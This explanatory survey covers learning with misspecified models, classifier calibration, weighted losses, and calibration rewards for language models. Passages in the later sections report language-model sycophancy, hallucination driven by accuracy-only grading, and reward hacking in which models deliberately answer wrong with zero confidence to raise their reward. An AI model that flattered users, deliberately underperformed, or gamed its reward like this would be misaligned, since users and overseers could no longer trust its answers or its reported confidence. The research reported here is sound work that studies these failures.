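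A small revision can succeed where this large one failed. Fudenberg and Lanzani describe sellers who must charge either $2 or $10 for a product. Demand is really 42 minus four times the price, so charging $2 brings in $68 on average and charging $10 brings in $20. The sellers believe that each extra dollar reduces sales by at most 2.5 units. Sales at either price give them evidence that the other would be better, so in equilibrium a quarter of them charge $2 and the rest charge $10. Sellers who consider a slightly steeper drop in sales possible conclude that they should always charge $2. They earn far more than the others, and their view spreads.

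Newcomers can also help without doing well, because people with the old model can learn from the results of the newcomers' unusual choices. But if the old model already explains everything people see, as with the worker whose income involves no luck, no new theory can fit better and the mistake persists. Fudenberg and Lanzani suggest that closed groups of similar people are more prone to keep wrong beliefs, since people with different preferences would act differently and learn from one another's results.

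Most of the theory takes people's models as given. In their survey, Esponda and Pouzo note that researchers have only begun to work out which wrong models people keep and how people should act when they know their model is only an approximation.

### Failing to learn with the right model

A correct model does not guarantee correct learning if the learner's own choices supply the data. Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026), in *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I*, consider a firm that chooses its advertising x and observes sales of

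α + βx + random noise

The firm knows this formula but has to learn the baseline α and the return β. If advertising costs x²/2, the firm does best in each period by setting x equal to its current estimate of β.

Suppose the baseline and the return are both 10, but the firm believes they are 19 and 9. It sets x to 9 and expects sales of 19 + 9 × 9 = 100. True average sales are 10 + 10 × 9, which is also 100, so the results confirm the firm's belief. To separate the baseline from the return, the firm would have to keep varying its advertising.

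Random noise in sales keeps shifting the firm's estimate of the return, and therefore its advertising, but Kaji and colleagues prove that this doesn't create enough variation to correct the estimate. A small change in advertising provides little information about the return, so the estimate moves only slightly and the next change in advertising is smaller still. The total amount of information stays finite. For almost every true value of α and β, the firm is certain to end up with a wrong estimate of the return.

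In a simulation, 2,000 such firms all started with the same belief, centred on the truth. After 5,000 periods their estimates had almost stopped changing. By then 56% overestimated their baseline sales and underestimated the return on advertising, and 44% made the opposite mistake. The theorem does not give the size of the errors, and small ones reduce a firm's expected payoff only slightly. Setting x to 9 instead of 10, for example, lowers it from 60 to 59.5.

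The result covers many smooth decision rules, including those of automated systems and AI agents told to maximise each period's return. Some rules are exceptions. For example, a learner that adjusts its action to keep the predicted outcome at a fixed target can learn the truth with a probability close to one. The firm's problem is a search limit, because it can represent the truth but its own behaviour stops producing the evidence. Deliberate experiments would solve this, but they wouldn't persuade the flat-rate worker, who attributes every change in the rate to chance.

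### Incentives for people with wrong models

A designer who knows about a misperception can allow for it. In the worked example, a tax authority that wants people to earn $50,000 could replace the progressive tax with a flat rate of 50%. The flat-rate worker can represent this tax, so they learn the right rate and choose to earn $50,000. A worker who understands the system makes the same choice. But the tax bill doubles to $25,000, so the authority would have to return $12,500 to leave people as well off as under the progressive tax at that income.

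If the authority returns the money as a separate payment, behaviour doesn't change. If it subtracts the credit from the tax bill instead, the flat-rate worker mistakes the smaller bill for a lower rate and settles at an income of about $68,300, even further from the optimum than before. Ito makes the same point about an American climate bill from 2009, which recommended compensating households through a fixed credit on their electricity bills. Its drafters wanted to preserve the incentive to save electricity, but customers who respond to the average price would use more.

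In *Dynamics and Contracts for an Agent with Misspecified Beliefs*, Li and Oikonomou (2024) study an employer who can see results but not effort, and an employee with wrong beliefs about how effort affects those results. The contract therefore has to make effort look worthwhile under beliefs that the resulting data will support. When the employee has only two possible actions, Li and Oikonomou show that the frequency of each action generally converges to a Berk-Nash equilibrium. They also give an efficient way to find the most profitable contract, by working out the best payments for each combination of actions and beliefs that could sustain each other.

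Li and Oikonomou find that a slight error in the employee's model can greatly reduce what the employer earns, even under the best contract. They leave the design of more robust contracts as an open problem. When the employee has three or more actions to choose from, their behaviour may never settle, so the employer would have no stable response to plan for.

### Learners without explicit beliefs

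*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) applies this theory to language models by treating them as if they held beliefs about what earns approval. Its main example is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users who are wrong. Suppose that correcting the user wins approval 90% of the time and agreeing wins it 60% of the time. In the theory, the language model can't estimate these two rates separately. If it believes that agreeing wins approval with probability θ, it must believe that correcting wins approval with probability 1 − θ.

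A language model that always agrees gets 60% approval and estimates that corrections would get only 40%, so it keeps agreeing, even though honesty would win more approval. One that starts by correcting users gets 90% approval and keeps correcting them. Honesty is the only lasting outcome if corrections win approval more than half the time and agreement wins it less than half the time. If both win it less than half the time, the model keeps switching, because whichever answer it is giving looks worse than the other. A learner with an accurate model of approval would choose honesty whenever honesty won more approval.

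Xu and colleagues report that experiments on six families of language models matched these predictions. But this doesn't establish that the models hold this belief. A learner that rarely tried correcting users could also remain sycophantic, because it had too little evidence about what happens when it does.

The theory requires a learner that predicts the payoffs of its actions and chooses the action with the best prediction. These predictions need not be conscious or verbal. A program that fits a tax formula to its data and picks the income with the highest predicted payoff meets the definition as well as a person does. A reinforcement learner that builds a model of its environment and plans with it roughly meets it too.

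The theory applies much less well when payoffs directly adjust a learner's behaviour, because false beliefs about the payoffs can't mislead a learner whose choices don't depend on them. A program with no concept of tax could try incomes of $66,700 and $60,000, receive about $22,200 and $24,000, and keep moving down until it reached $50,000. Similarly, reward-based training that samples both answers from a language model would tend to reinforce an honest answer with 90% approval over an agreeable one with 60%. Such a learner still has to try the alternatives, and it can fail for other reasons. Losing bidders in second-price auctions, for example, failed when all their bids earned the same payoff.

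## Classifiers trained on a proper loss they cannot fully minimise

The flat-rate worker settled on the best-fitting wrong belief because the worker could not hold any belief that matched the tax. Many classifiers are limited in a similar way. A classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes, such as healthy and ill, usually by giving each class a probability. Developers train it to minimise a proper loss, which is a proper scoring rule used as a penalty. True probabilities give the lowest expected loss, but a classifier can express only some prediction rules, and the one with the lowest expected loss among them may be badly calibrated.

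### The best straight line

Suppose a clinic scores patients 0, 1 or 2 for a symptom, with equal numbers of patients at each score. The clinic's classifier can only fit a straight line, so each extra point must add the same amount to the predicted chance of illness. The table shows the line with the lowest Brier score.

| Symptom score | True chance of illness | Best straight line |
|---|---|---|
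| 0 | 10% | 0% |
| 1 | 10% | 30% |
| 2 | 70% | 60% |

Only 10% of the patients given a 30% chance are ill. The line has an average Brier score of 0.15, compared with 0.13 for the true probabilities, and more data would not improve that score. The classifier could also express a perfectly calibrated rule, which gives everyone a 30% chance. But that rule scores worse, at 0.21, because it doesn't distinguish between patients. Minimising the proper loss therefore favours the line over the calibrated rule.

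Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, give an example with logistic regression, a standard method that fits an S-shaped curve. Two classes are equally common. A measurement is spread evenly between −3 and 1 in the first class and between −1 and 3 in the second. A measurement between −1 and 1 is equally likely to come from either class, but over that range the best logistic curve raises the predicted probability of the second class from about 19% to 81%. The user guide of scikit-learn, a popular software library, nevertheless claimed that logistic regression gives well calibrated predictions by default because it directly optimises a proper loss.

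### When a restricted classifier is still calibrated

The clinic could correct its predictions without looking at the patients again, by reporting 10% whenever the classifier outputs 0% or 30%, and 70% whenever it outputs 60%. This lowers the Brier score from 0.15 to 0.13. Błasiok and colleagues show that a classifier is perfectly calibrated exactly when no such relabelling of its outputs would lower a strictly proper loss. For all the cases given a 30% chance, the single prediction with the lowest expected loss is the actual frequency of illness among them, so relabelling those cases can lower the loss unless that frequency is 30%.

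Some simple models can make these corrections themselves. A decision tree sorts cases through a series of questions and gives each final group a probability, so relabelling only means changing those probabilities. Even a tree with poorly chosen questions should be calibrated once training has optimised the probabilities.

Neural networks can't express every possible relabelling and are never perfectly calibrated, so Błasiok and colleagues prove a version that allows for small errors. They measure miscalibration by the smooth calibration error. If f is the prediction and y is 1 or 0 depending on the outcome, then

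smCE = highest average of (y − f)·ψ(f), over all permitted weightings ψ

A weighting ψ gives each prediction a number between −1 and 1. Two weights can't differ by more than their predictions do, so nearly equal predictions get nearly equal weights. The definition amounts to searching for a pattern in the errors, with positive weights where predictions are too low and negative weights where they are too high. For the clinic, one of the best weightings gives 0.3 to the predictions of 0% and 60% and 0 to the prediction of 30%. The smooth calibration error is then (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.3)/3, or 0.02.

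The post-processing gap is the most that a simple adjustment of the outputs could lower the loss. For the Brier score,

pGap = average of (y − f)² − lowest average of (y − f − η(f))²

where the adjustment η obeys the same limit on how fast it changes. The clinic's corrections of +10, −20 and +10 points just meet this limit, so its gap is 0.15 − 0.13 = 0.02. The theorem relates the two quantities for any classifier and any data:

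smCE² ≤ pGap ≤ 2·smCE

Both halves of the proof come from expanding the square. An adjustment η lowers the average loss by

2 × average of (y − f)·η(f) − average of η(f)²

The average in the first term is at most smCE, and the second term only reduces the gain, so no adjustment can gain more than 2·smCE. Simple adjustments can therefore help a nearly calibrated classifier only a little.

For the other half, let β be the average product of the errors with any permitted weighting ψ. If each prediction is adjusted by β·ψ(f), the first term of the gain becomes 2β², and the second is at most β² because ψ never exceeds 1 in size. The adjustment therefore gains at least β². If it pushes a prediction below 0 or above 1, moving the prediction back to the nearest limit never reduces the gain. Since β can be as large as smCE, the gap must be at least smCE². To guarantee a smooth calibration error of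 0.01 or less, training has to bring the gap down to 0.0001.

Most classifiers are trained on cross-entropy instead, and for that loss the gap as defined above can be arbitrarily larger than the calibration error. A similar theorem holds if the adjustments apply to the logit, the number that the network converts to a probability.

### Why large networks may qualify

This condition is much weaker than reaching the lowest possible loss. A network can be far from the true probabilities and still be calibrated, as long as no simple adjustment of its outputs would lower its loss. Błasiok and colleagues think large networks often meet this condition because a few extra layers can make such an adjustment. If adding layers would noticeably improve a leading network, its developers would probably have added them. Gradient descent may also find these adjustments easily and have made them by the end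 of training, though Błasiok and colleagues call this speculative.

They prove a related result for training that minimises the Brier score plus λ times a measure of the network's complexity. Suppose any simple adjustment can be built into the network by adding at most one unit of complexity. If an adjustment could lower the loss by more than λ, building it in would lower the total, so the network that minimises the total has a gap of at most λ and a smooth calibration error of at most √λ. Whether ordinary training behaves like this is an open question.

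The theorem concerns the loss on the whole population of cases, which may explain why an earlier generation of image classifiers was poorly calibrated. Developers trained those networks to fit small datasets perfectly, so adjustments that couldn't lower the loss on the training images would still have lowered it on new ones. The two losses have less room to differ when networks are trained on enormous datasets. Logistic regression has a different problem. Its curve has a fixed shape, so it can't make the needed adjustment however much data it has.

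### Decisions based on nearly calibrated predictions

Predictions with a small smooth calibration error can still be unsafe to act on. Suppose half of a clinic's patients are ill, and its classifier gives every ill patient a 49.9% chance of illness and every healthy patient a 50.1% chance. The smooth calibration error is only about 0.0005, since moving each prediction by a tenth of a percentage point would make them all 50% and perfectly calibrated. But a doctor who treats only the patients above 50% would treat every healthy patient and no ill ones. *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2026) proves that examples like this exist however small the error is.

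One remedy is to add random noise to the predictions. If the clinic shifts each prediction by a random amount of up to ten points either way, the doctor will be right about half the time, which is the best anyone could do with a calibrated forecast of 50%. *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (2025) shows that with the right amount of noise, the extra loss from acting on the predictions is at most proportional to the square root of the calibration error, and that this bound is tight. The guarantee holds for every bounded proper loss, so it applies even when the developer doesn't know the decision-maker's losses, but it compares the noisy predictions only with those of calibrated classifiers. Gopalan and colleagues extend the comparison to any similar classifier, calibrated or not, after noise is added to that classifier's predictions and they are relabelled in any way. This guarantee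 weakens as the two classifiers become less similar.

### Calibration from predicting text

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) applies the same reasoning to language models. Pretraining uses cross-entropy loss to train a model to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a large body of text. A model with only this training, called a base model, usually has well-calibrated next-token probabilities. In multiple-choice questions, where one token is the whole answer, that token's probability can serve as the model's confidence. But a model can answer an open question about the capital of France with "Paris", "It's Paris" or a full sentence, so no single token's probability shows how confident it is in Paris.

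Nakkiran and colleagues therefore sample 50 answers to each question and group them by meaning. If 35 mean Paris, the model's semantic confidence in Paris is 70%. The model is semantically calibrated if its most common answer is right on 70% of the questions where it has 70% confidence, and likewise at every other confidence level. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense if and only if it meets a condition like that of Błasiok and colleagues, which is that the loss can't be reduced by raising or lowering the probability of all the wordings of the most common answer by an amount that depends only on the confidence.

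Such an adjustment is harder for a language model than for an ordinary classifier, because a language model writes one token at a time. To make Paris-type answers less likely whenever its confidence is 70%, it has to change the probability of its first token, before it has produced an answer. It therefore needs an internal estimate of how likely it is to answer Paris, but not of whether Paris is correct. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model with these estimates could make the adjustment with little extra computation. They assume, without a full proof, that pretraining finds improvements that are easy to learn.

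They tested this in over 650 evaluations on trivia and mathematics questions, using models with 0.5 billion to about 70 billion parameters. Base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, whether they replied in a word or a sentence. Small models were about as well calibrated as large ones, even though they got fewer answers right. Models trained further on rewards or preferences, which are not proper losses, were often overconfident.

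Base models also lost calibration on mathematics when they reasoned step by step before answering. On school-level problems, their most common answer was almost always right but made up much less than 100% of the samples, so they were underconfident. This fits the theory, because a model that has to work out an answer can't predict it at the first token.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested this explanation more directly by training a small add-on for each of several base models to predict, from the question alone, how the model's own answers would be distributed. The models whose add-ons predicted this well were also better calibrated. This is only a correlation, found in one family of models on one set of mathematics problems, but it makes the theory more credible. It also gives developers a way to predict where a model will be calibrated without knowing any correct answers. These results concern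 how often a model gives an answer, which may differ from the confidence it states when a user asks.

### Weighting missed pneumonia 99 to 1

Someone still has to decide how to act on a classifier's probabilities, even when they are good. Suppose that missing a case of pneumonia is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. If the chance of pneumonia is p, ignoring it has an expected harm of 99p and diagnosing it has an expected harm of 1 − p, so a doctor should diagnose pneumonia whenever p exceeds 1%. A developer can apply this cut-off to an ordinary classifier after training. Many instead multiply the loss on pneumonia cases by 99 during training, hoping that the classifier will learn what matters most.

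Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) found in *Misaligned by Design* that training a classifier with a weighted loss can make it do worse on that same loss. They used 91,324 chest X-rays, each labelled with one disease or with no finding, to train copies of a 121-layer neural network that started from parameters learned on ordinary photographs. They trained some copies with the 99-to-1 weights and others without, then adjusted the unweighted copies' predictions using a formula that accounts for the weights. The unweighted copies had a lower weighted loss than the weighted ones at every stage of training and in all five runs.

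The same thing happened with everyday images. Autor and colleagues fine-tuned a vision transformer on the standard datasets CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. In each, they gave the extra weight to the class the network found hardest, because the network was already almost perfect on the others. The table shows the weighted loss at each run's best point, averaged over five runs.

| Class weighted 99 to 1 | Trained with weights | Adjusted afterwards | Reduction |
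|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 7.0% |
| Enlarged heart | 0.401 | 0.383 | 4.5% |
| Collapsed lung | 0.370 | 0.347 | 6.2% |
| Infiltration of the lung | 0.214 | 0.211 | 1.4% |
| Cat (CIFAR-10) | 0.033 | 0.024 | 27% |
| Maple tree (CIFAR-100) | 0.188 | 0.159 | 15% |

The worst run without weights beat the best run with them in every row except infiltration. The benefit for diagnoses was smaller, because a better probability changes a diagnosis only if it crosses a cut-off. A score that counts correct classifications by their weight rose from 0.292 to 0.309 for pneumonia, but didn't change on average for an enlarged heart or infiltration. Without the adjustment, the networks trained without weights did worse on the weighted loss than those trained with them.

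### Incentives to choose and incentives to learn

Autor and colleagues explain the result by separating two tasks that the loss rewards. The classifier has to learn which X-rays are more likely to show pneumonia, and it has to choose what to output given what it has learned. They analyse the network's incentives as if it did these tasks in two steps, but they don't claim that it really does.

The weights give the right incentive for choosing. Suppose the classifier has learned that a patient has a chance q of pneumonia. With two classes and weights w₁ for pneumonia and w₀ for its absence, the output with the lowest expected weighted loss is

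w₁q / (w₁q + w₀(1 − q))

With weights of 99 to 1, the best output for a 1% chance is 50%, for a 10% chance 92%, and for an even chance 99%. The weighted loss is no longer proper, since it rewards inflated probabilities, but this inflation is intended. An output above 50% means that the chance is above 1%, which is exactly when the doctor should diagnose pneumonia. Autor and colleagues prove a general version of this formula for any number of classes and use it to adjust the unweighted predictions. For class weights like these, the formula can also be reversed, so weighted and unweighted training would be equally good if both led the classifier to learn the same thing.

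The incentive for learning is different, because gradient descent improves a network only where improvement lowers the loss. Suppose a classifier gives a group of patients a 50% chance of pneumonia, but could learn to divide them equally into patients with a 20% chance and patients with an 80% chance. Learning this distinction would lower the expected loss by 28% under ordinary cross-entropy, but by only 15% under the 99-to-1 weights. The gain is smaller because the best outputs for the two groups under those weights are 96% and 99.7%, both close to the 99% the classifier would output without the distinction. If all the weight were on pneumonia, the classifier could minimise its loss by always outputting 100%, so using the X-ray wouldn't lower the loss further. Increasing all the weights in proportion wouldn't restore the incentive, because developers would normally offset the change by taking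 smaller training steps.

This account fits the pneumonia result less well than it might seem to, because the same formula gives the opposite answer at low probabilities. If a classifier learns to divide a group of patients with a 1% chance of pneumonia into those with a 0.2% chance and those with a 1.8% chance, the loss falls by 7% without weights and by 15% with them. Autor and colleagues acknowledge that weights can strengthen the incentive at extreme probabilities, and suggest that weighted training might be better where early learning is very easy. But only 0.3% of their training images showed pneumonia, so low probabilities must have been common. The theory may fit better when there are many classes, as in these experiments, because a heavy weight on one class leaves little reward for telling the others apart. In earlier work on pneumonia with only two classes, three of the same researchers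 found statistically significant but small effects in the same direction.

A simpler explanation is that heavy weights make training noisier. The training set contained roughly 200 pneumonia images, and the weights gave them over a fifth of the total influence on the loss. Autor and colleagues reject a related statistical argument because, if it were right, unweighted training should have done better even without the adjustment, and it didn't. Their reason doesn't seem decisive, because unadjusted predictions are bound to score badly on a loss that rewards inflated ones. The experiments give good evidence that weighting made these networks worse, but weaker evidence for any particular explanation.

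### When weighting helps

Importance weights are most useful when a model is too simple to fit all its data. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (Byrd and Lipton, 2018) gives the example of fitting a straight line to a curve. The line can't fit the whole curve, so the weights determine where it misses. A large network that can classify every training example correctly doesn't face this trade-off. Byrd and Lipton trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with weights ranging from 256:1 in favour of one class to 256:1 in favour of the other. The weights changed the networks' decisions early in training, but the effect had almost disappeared after many passes through the data.

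Byrd and Lipton found that the weights keep part of their effect when training includes a penalty on large parameters or batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) shows that they also keep their influence if the loss on confidently correct answers shrinks slowly enough, but cross-entropy shrinks too quickly. The chest X-ray networks used batch normalisation and reached their best results within ten passes through the data, so it is not surprising that the weights still had an effect there, though a harmful one.

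Research on business decisions shows more precisely how expressive limits matter. A company deciding how much stock to order can fit a model of demand and then choose the best order for that model, or it can pick the model whose orders would have been cheapest on past data. *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* (2023) proves that, with enough data, fitting demand first is better if some version of the model matches the truth, and training on the costs is better if none does. *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2025) shows that this switch is gradual. Fitting first can still be better when the model is only slightly wrong, but training on the costs is better once it is wrong enough.

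The clinic's straight line illustrates why. If missing an illness is four times as bad as a false alarm, the clinic should treat patients whose chance of illness exceeds 20%. The line with the best Brier score gives the middle group a 30% chance, so the clinic treats them, although only 10% are ill. A line trained to minimise the harm from wrong decisions might give the three groups 0%, 15% and 30%. These probabilities have a worse Brier score but lead to the right decision for every group. Relabelling the original outputs would also correct the decisions, so training on harm is most useful when relabelling isn't possible.

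Comparisons on real data mostly favour leaving the costs until the decision. *Predict-then-optimize or predict-and-optimize?* (Vanderschueren, Verdonck and colleagues, 2022) found that, on nine datasets, using costs to set the cut-off was generally more effective than training with them or doing both. *When Single-Dataset Conclusions Fail* (Musayev, 2026) found less difference across 45 tasks, 30 of them artificial. It measured F1, a score from 0 to 1 that rewards finding rare cases without raising too many false alarms. Choosing a better cut-off raised F1 by 0.059 on average, and combining this with class weights raised it by 0.055. Combining it with SMOTE, which adds artificial examples of the rare class to the training data, raised it by 0.076. The benefit of SMOTE varied by model, from 0.170 for a small neural network to 0.005 for logistic regression.

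But SMOTE tends to damage calibration, which F1 doesn't measure. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a review, found that none of the 71 empirical studies it covered reported a measure of calibration. It describes separate experiments with logistic regression in which adding or removing training examples led to large overestimates of the rare class's probability, and improved the balance between missed cases and false alarms no more than moving the cut-off did. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) found that in classifiers built from many decision trees, calibration got steadily worse as developers added examples of the rare class. A formula can undo the distortion from removing common cases, much as Autor and colleagues' formula can undo class weights. That correction doesn't work for SMOTE, which changes what the rare cases look like as well as how many there are, so developers who use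 SMOTE have to recalibrate the classifier on real data.

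## Language models rewarded for honest confidence

A language model is often well calibrated after pretraining, but developers usually then train it with reinforcement learning. For questions with a known answer, the standard reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, regardless of the model's stated confidence. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) used this reward to train Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters. Its average confidence on a set of competition problems rose from about 88% to more than 98%, although it solved only about two fifths of them.

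Adding a proper scoring rule to the reward does not reliably make a language model well calibrated. Models trained on the same reward, which provably favours honesty, have ended up anywhere from almost perfectly calibrated to badly overconfident.

### Why right-or-wrong grading favours guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, compare language models to students taking an exam that gives no marks for a blank. A guess with a 25% chance of being right earns 0.25 points on average, while saying "I don't know" earns none. Guessing is a dominant strategy because a wrong guess scores no lower than declining to answer.

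Developers also choose between models using benchmarks that score answers in this way. Of ten influential benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, only one gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three quarters of its answers wrong. It still scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which often declined to answer and made far fewer mistakes.

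Examiners have long discouraged guessing by deducting marks for wrong answers. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses L points, a guess with a chance p of being right earns p − L(1 − p) points on average, which is positive only when p exceeds L/(1 + L). Guessing is therefore worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above 50% for a penalty of 1 point, 75% for a penalty of 3 and 90% for a penalty of 9.

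Kalai and colleagues propose describing the scoring in the question itself, and tried this with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. With a penalty of 1 point, all four scored better when the prompt explained the scoring, and GPT-5's average rose from 0.05 to 0.18. The models responded better to this information than the students did, who reported their beliefs less truthfully once they saw the payoffs of a quadratic rule. But the models did not respond enough at penalties of 3 and 9 points, where all four averaged less than zero and each would have scored higher by declining every question.

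### Correctness minus the Brier score

Declining to answer shows only that a model's confidence is below some threshold. *Beyond Binary Rewards* describes a method called RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, in which the model states a confidence with every answer. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, then

reward = c − (q − c)²

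Suppose the answer has a chance p of being right. The expected value of c is p, and the expected Brier score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², just as it was for the weather forecaster. The expected reward is therefore

p − p(1 − p) − (q − p)² = p² − (q − p)²

For any given answer, the model does best by stating q = p, which earns an average reward of p². Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. If the model states its confidence honestly, an answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average, and one with a 30% chance earns 0.09.

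Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, derived the same reward by considering users who tolerate different amounts of risk. Suppose a user wants an answer only if its chance of being right is at least t. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 point, and declining earns 2t − 1 points, so answering has the higher expected reward only when the chance of being right is above t. Let q be the model's stated confidence, and let c be 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the model answers whenever q is at least t, and every threshold from 0 to 1 is equally common, its average reward is 2qc − q². This equals the RLCR reward, c − (q − c)², because c² = c.

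### When a deliberate mistake pays

The correctness term is essential because the Brier score alone can favor useless answers given with honest confidence. For example, if a model's best answer has a 60% chance of being right, giving that answer and honestly stating 60% has an expected score of −0.24. If the model instead gives an answer that is certainly wrong and states 0%, it gets the highest possible score, 0.

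Adding a reward for correctness doesn't always solve this. Under correctness plus the logarithmic score, an answer with a 30% chance of being right earns, with honest confidence,

0.3 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.7 ln 0.7 ≈ −0.31

A deliberate mistake with 0% confidence again earns 0.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, worked out which rewards avoid the problem. Let f(q) be the reward for a right answer stated with confidence q, and g(q) the reward for a wrong one. If the scheme already makes honest confidence optimal, then as the chance of being right rises slightly from p, the expected reward changes at the rate f(p) − g(p), because a small adjustment to an optimal confidence has almost no effect. As confidence rises, f goes up and g goes down, so the gap between them is smallest at zero confidence. It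 is therefore enough to check that a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one when both are stated with almost no confidence.

The RLCR reward narrowly avoids encouraging deliberate mistakes, because a right answer and a wrong one both earn 0 when the model's stated confidence, q, is zero. If a developer doubles the weight on the Brier score, a right answer at zero confidence earns −1, while a wrong one still earns 0. The model then earns more on average by deliberately answering wrong with zero confidence whenever its best answer has less than a 50% chance of being right. If the reward is correctness plus the logarithmic score, that threshold is about 65%.

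A model must still happen to try this strategy during training before the reward can reinforce it. Tan and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on two sets of mathematics problems and two versions of HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several supplied paragraphs. In one version they removed some of the paragraphs. The table gives accuracy on medium-difficulty questions, except for the ordinary version of HotpotQA, where the questions were hard.

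| Reward | BigMath | DeepMath | HotpotQA, paragraphs removed | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 75.5% | 39.4% | 42.5% | 65.7% |
| Correctness minus Brier score (RLCR) | 74.8% | 38.0% | 41.8% | 65.0% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier score | 75.2% | 0.0% | 23.2% | 65.1% |
| Correctness plus logarithmic score | 69.8% | 0.0% | 6.2% | 64.7% |
| Brier score alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

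With the doubled Brier score, the model gave up on DeepMath entirely but answered BigMath questions as well as before. On HotpotQA with paragraphs removed, it gave up selectively, with accuracy falling by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, where a deliberate mistake is more likely to increase the reward. Some of its final responses were just "Unknown" with a confidence of zero.

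*Beyond Binary Rewards* also reported mixed results. In a small artificial task, a 7-billion-parameter model had to predict the next draw from five options after seeing at most five earlier draws. When rewarded for correctness plus the logarithmic score, it learned to give an invalid answer with zero confidence almost every time, while under RLCR it got 34% right. But the same kind of model didn't learn this strategy when trained on HotpotQA with the logarithmic score. It kept an accuracy of 59.5%, even though its training questions also had paragraphs missing. Tan and colleagues' smaller model collapsed on very similar data. RLCR's developers suspect that both the data and the size of the model matter, but nobody has established when a model will learn the strategy.

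A flawed reward can therefore work well for a learner that doesn't explore enough to exploit it. A hybrid of the Brier and logarithmic scores is sound by Tan and colleagues' test, but it cut accuracy on medium DeepMath questions from 39.4% to 22.6%.

### How well the honest reward works

For the main RLCR experiment, the developers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. They removed one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer from two thirds of the questions, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. To measure expected calibration error, they sorted answers into ten groups by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups.

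| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, six other datasets | Calibration error, six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, RLCR almost eliminated the calibration error with little loss of accuracy. On other kinds of questions, it more than halved the error compared with training on the correctness reward, but stated confidence was still off by about 21 percentage points on average. On those questions, the model could also give several incompatible answers to the same question with confidences that added up to more than 100%.

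The improvement came mainly from the reward. RLCR also has the model analyze its uncertainty in writing before stating a confidence. Asking the correctness-trained model to do the same lowered its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model's error was 0.09 even without the written analysis.

A low calibration error doesn't always mean that a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, every method got about 90% right. The correctness-trained model stated 85% to 100% confidence in every answer, as it did on all the datasets, so it happened to look well calibrated. Researchers therefore also measure discrimination, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. On HotpotQA, RLCR raised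 this score from 0.50 to 0.69.

RLCR's effect also varied between models. It lowered calibration error on HotpotQA from 0.38 to 0.09 for OLMo-2, an open model from another developer, but only from 0.36 to 0.23 for Qwen3-8B.

Tan and colleagues compared seven rewards that each make honesty strictly best. An ideal learner would state the same confidence under all of them, but their models did not. Some rewards penalize confidence that is 20 points too high more than confidence that is 20 points too low, and others do the reverse. In most experiments, models trained on the first kind were less overconfident than those trained on the second. The shape of a reward away from its optimum evidently matters when training stops short of that optimum.

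### Confidence values that training rarely tries

In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trace the shortfall to how models state their confidence before this training begins. They sampled ten responses per mathematics question from Qwen3-8B and two other models. Each model nearly always stated one of a few high values, even when its answer was wrong, and stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of its responses.

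This matters because reinforcement learning gets feedback only on the values that the model states. In a simplified version of the problem, the model chooses from a fixed list of confidence values. It has an adjustable score for each value, and a higher score makes that value more likely. If the model states value i with probability π_i, the gradient on that value's score is

π_i × (u_i − J)

where u_i is the expected reward for stating value i, and J is the average expected reward across all the values the model states. However much better a value is than the others, training can barely raise its score if the model hardly ever states it.

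Suppose an answer has a 50% chance of being right, and the model can state either 50% or 95%. The correctness reward is the same either way, so only the Brier part matters. Its expected value is −0.25 for stating 50% and −0.4525 for stating 95%. If the model states 95% in 98% of its responses, J is about −0.448, and the gradient towards 50% is 0.02 × 0.198, or about 0.004. If it states the two values equally often, J is about −0.351, and the gradient is 0.5 × 0.101, or about 0.05. The honest answer of 50% has the same advantage in expected reward in both cases, but the gradient towards it is nearly 13 times as large in the second.

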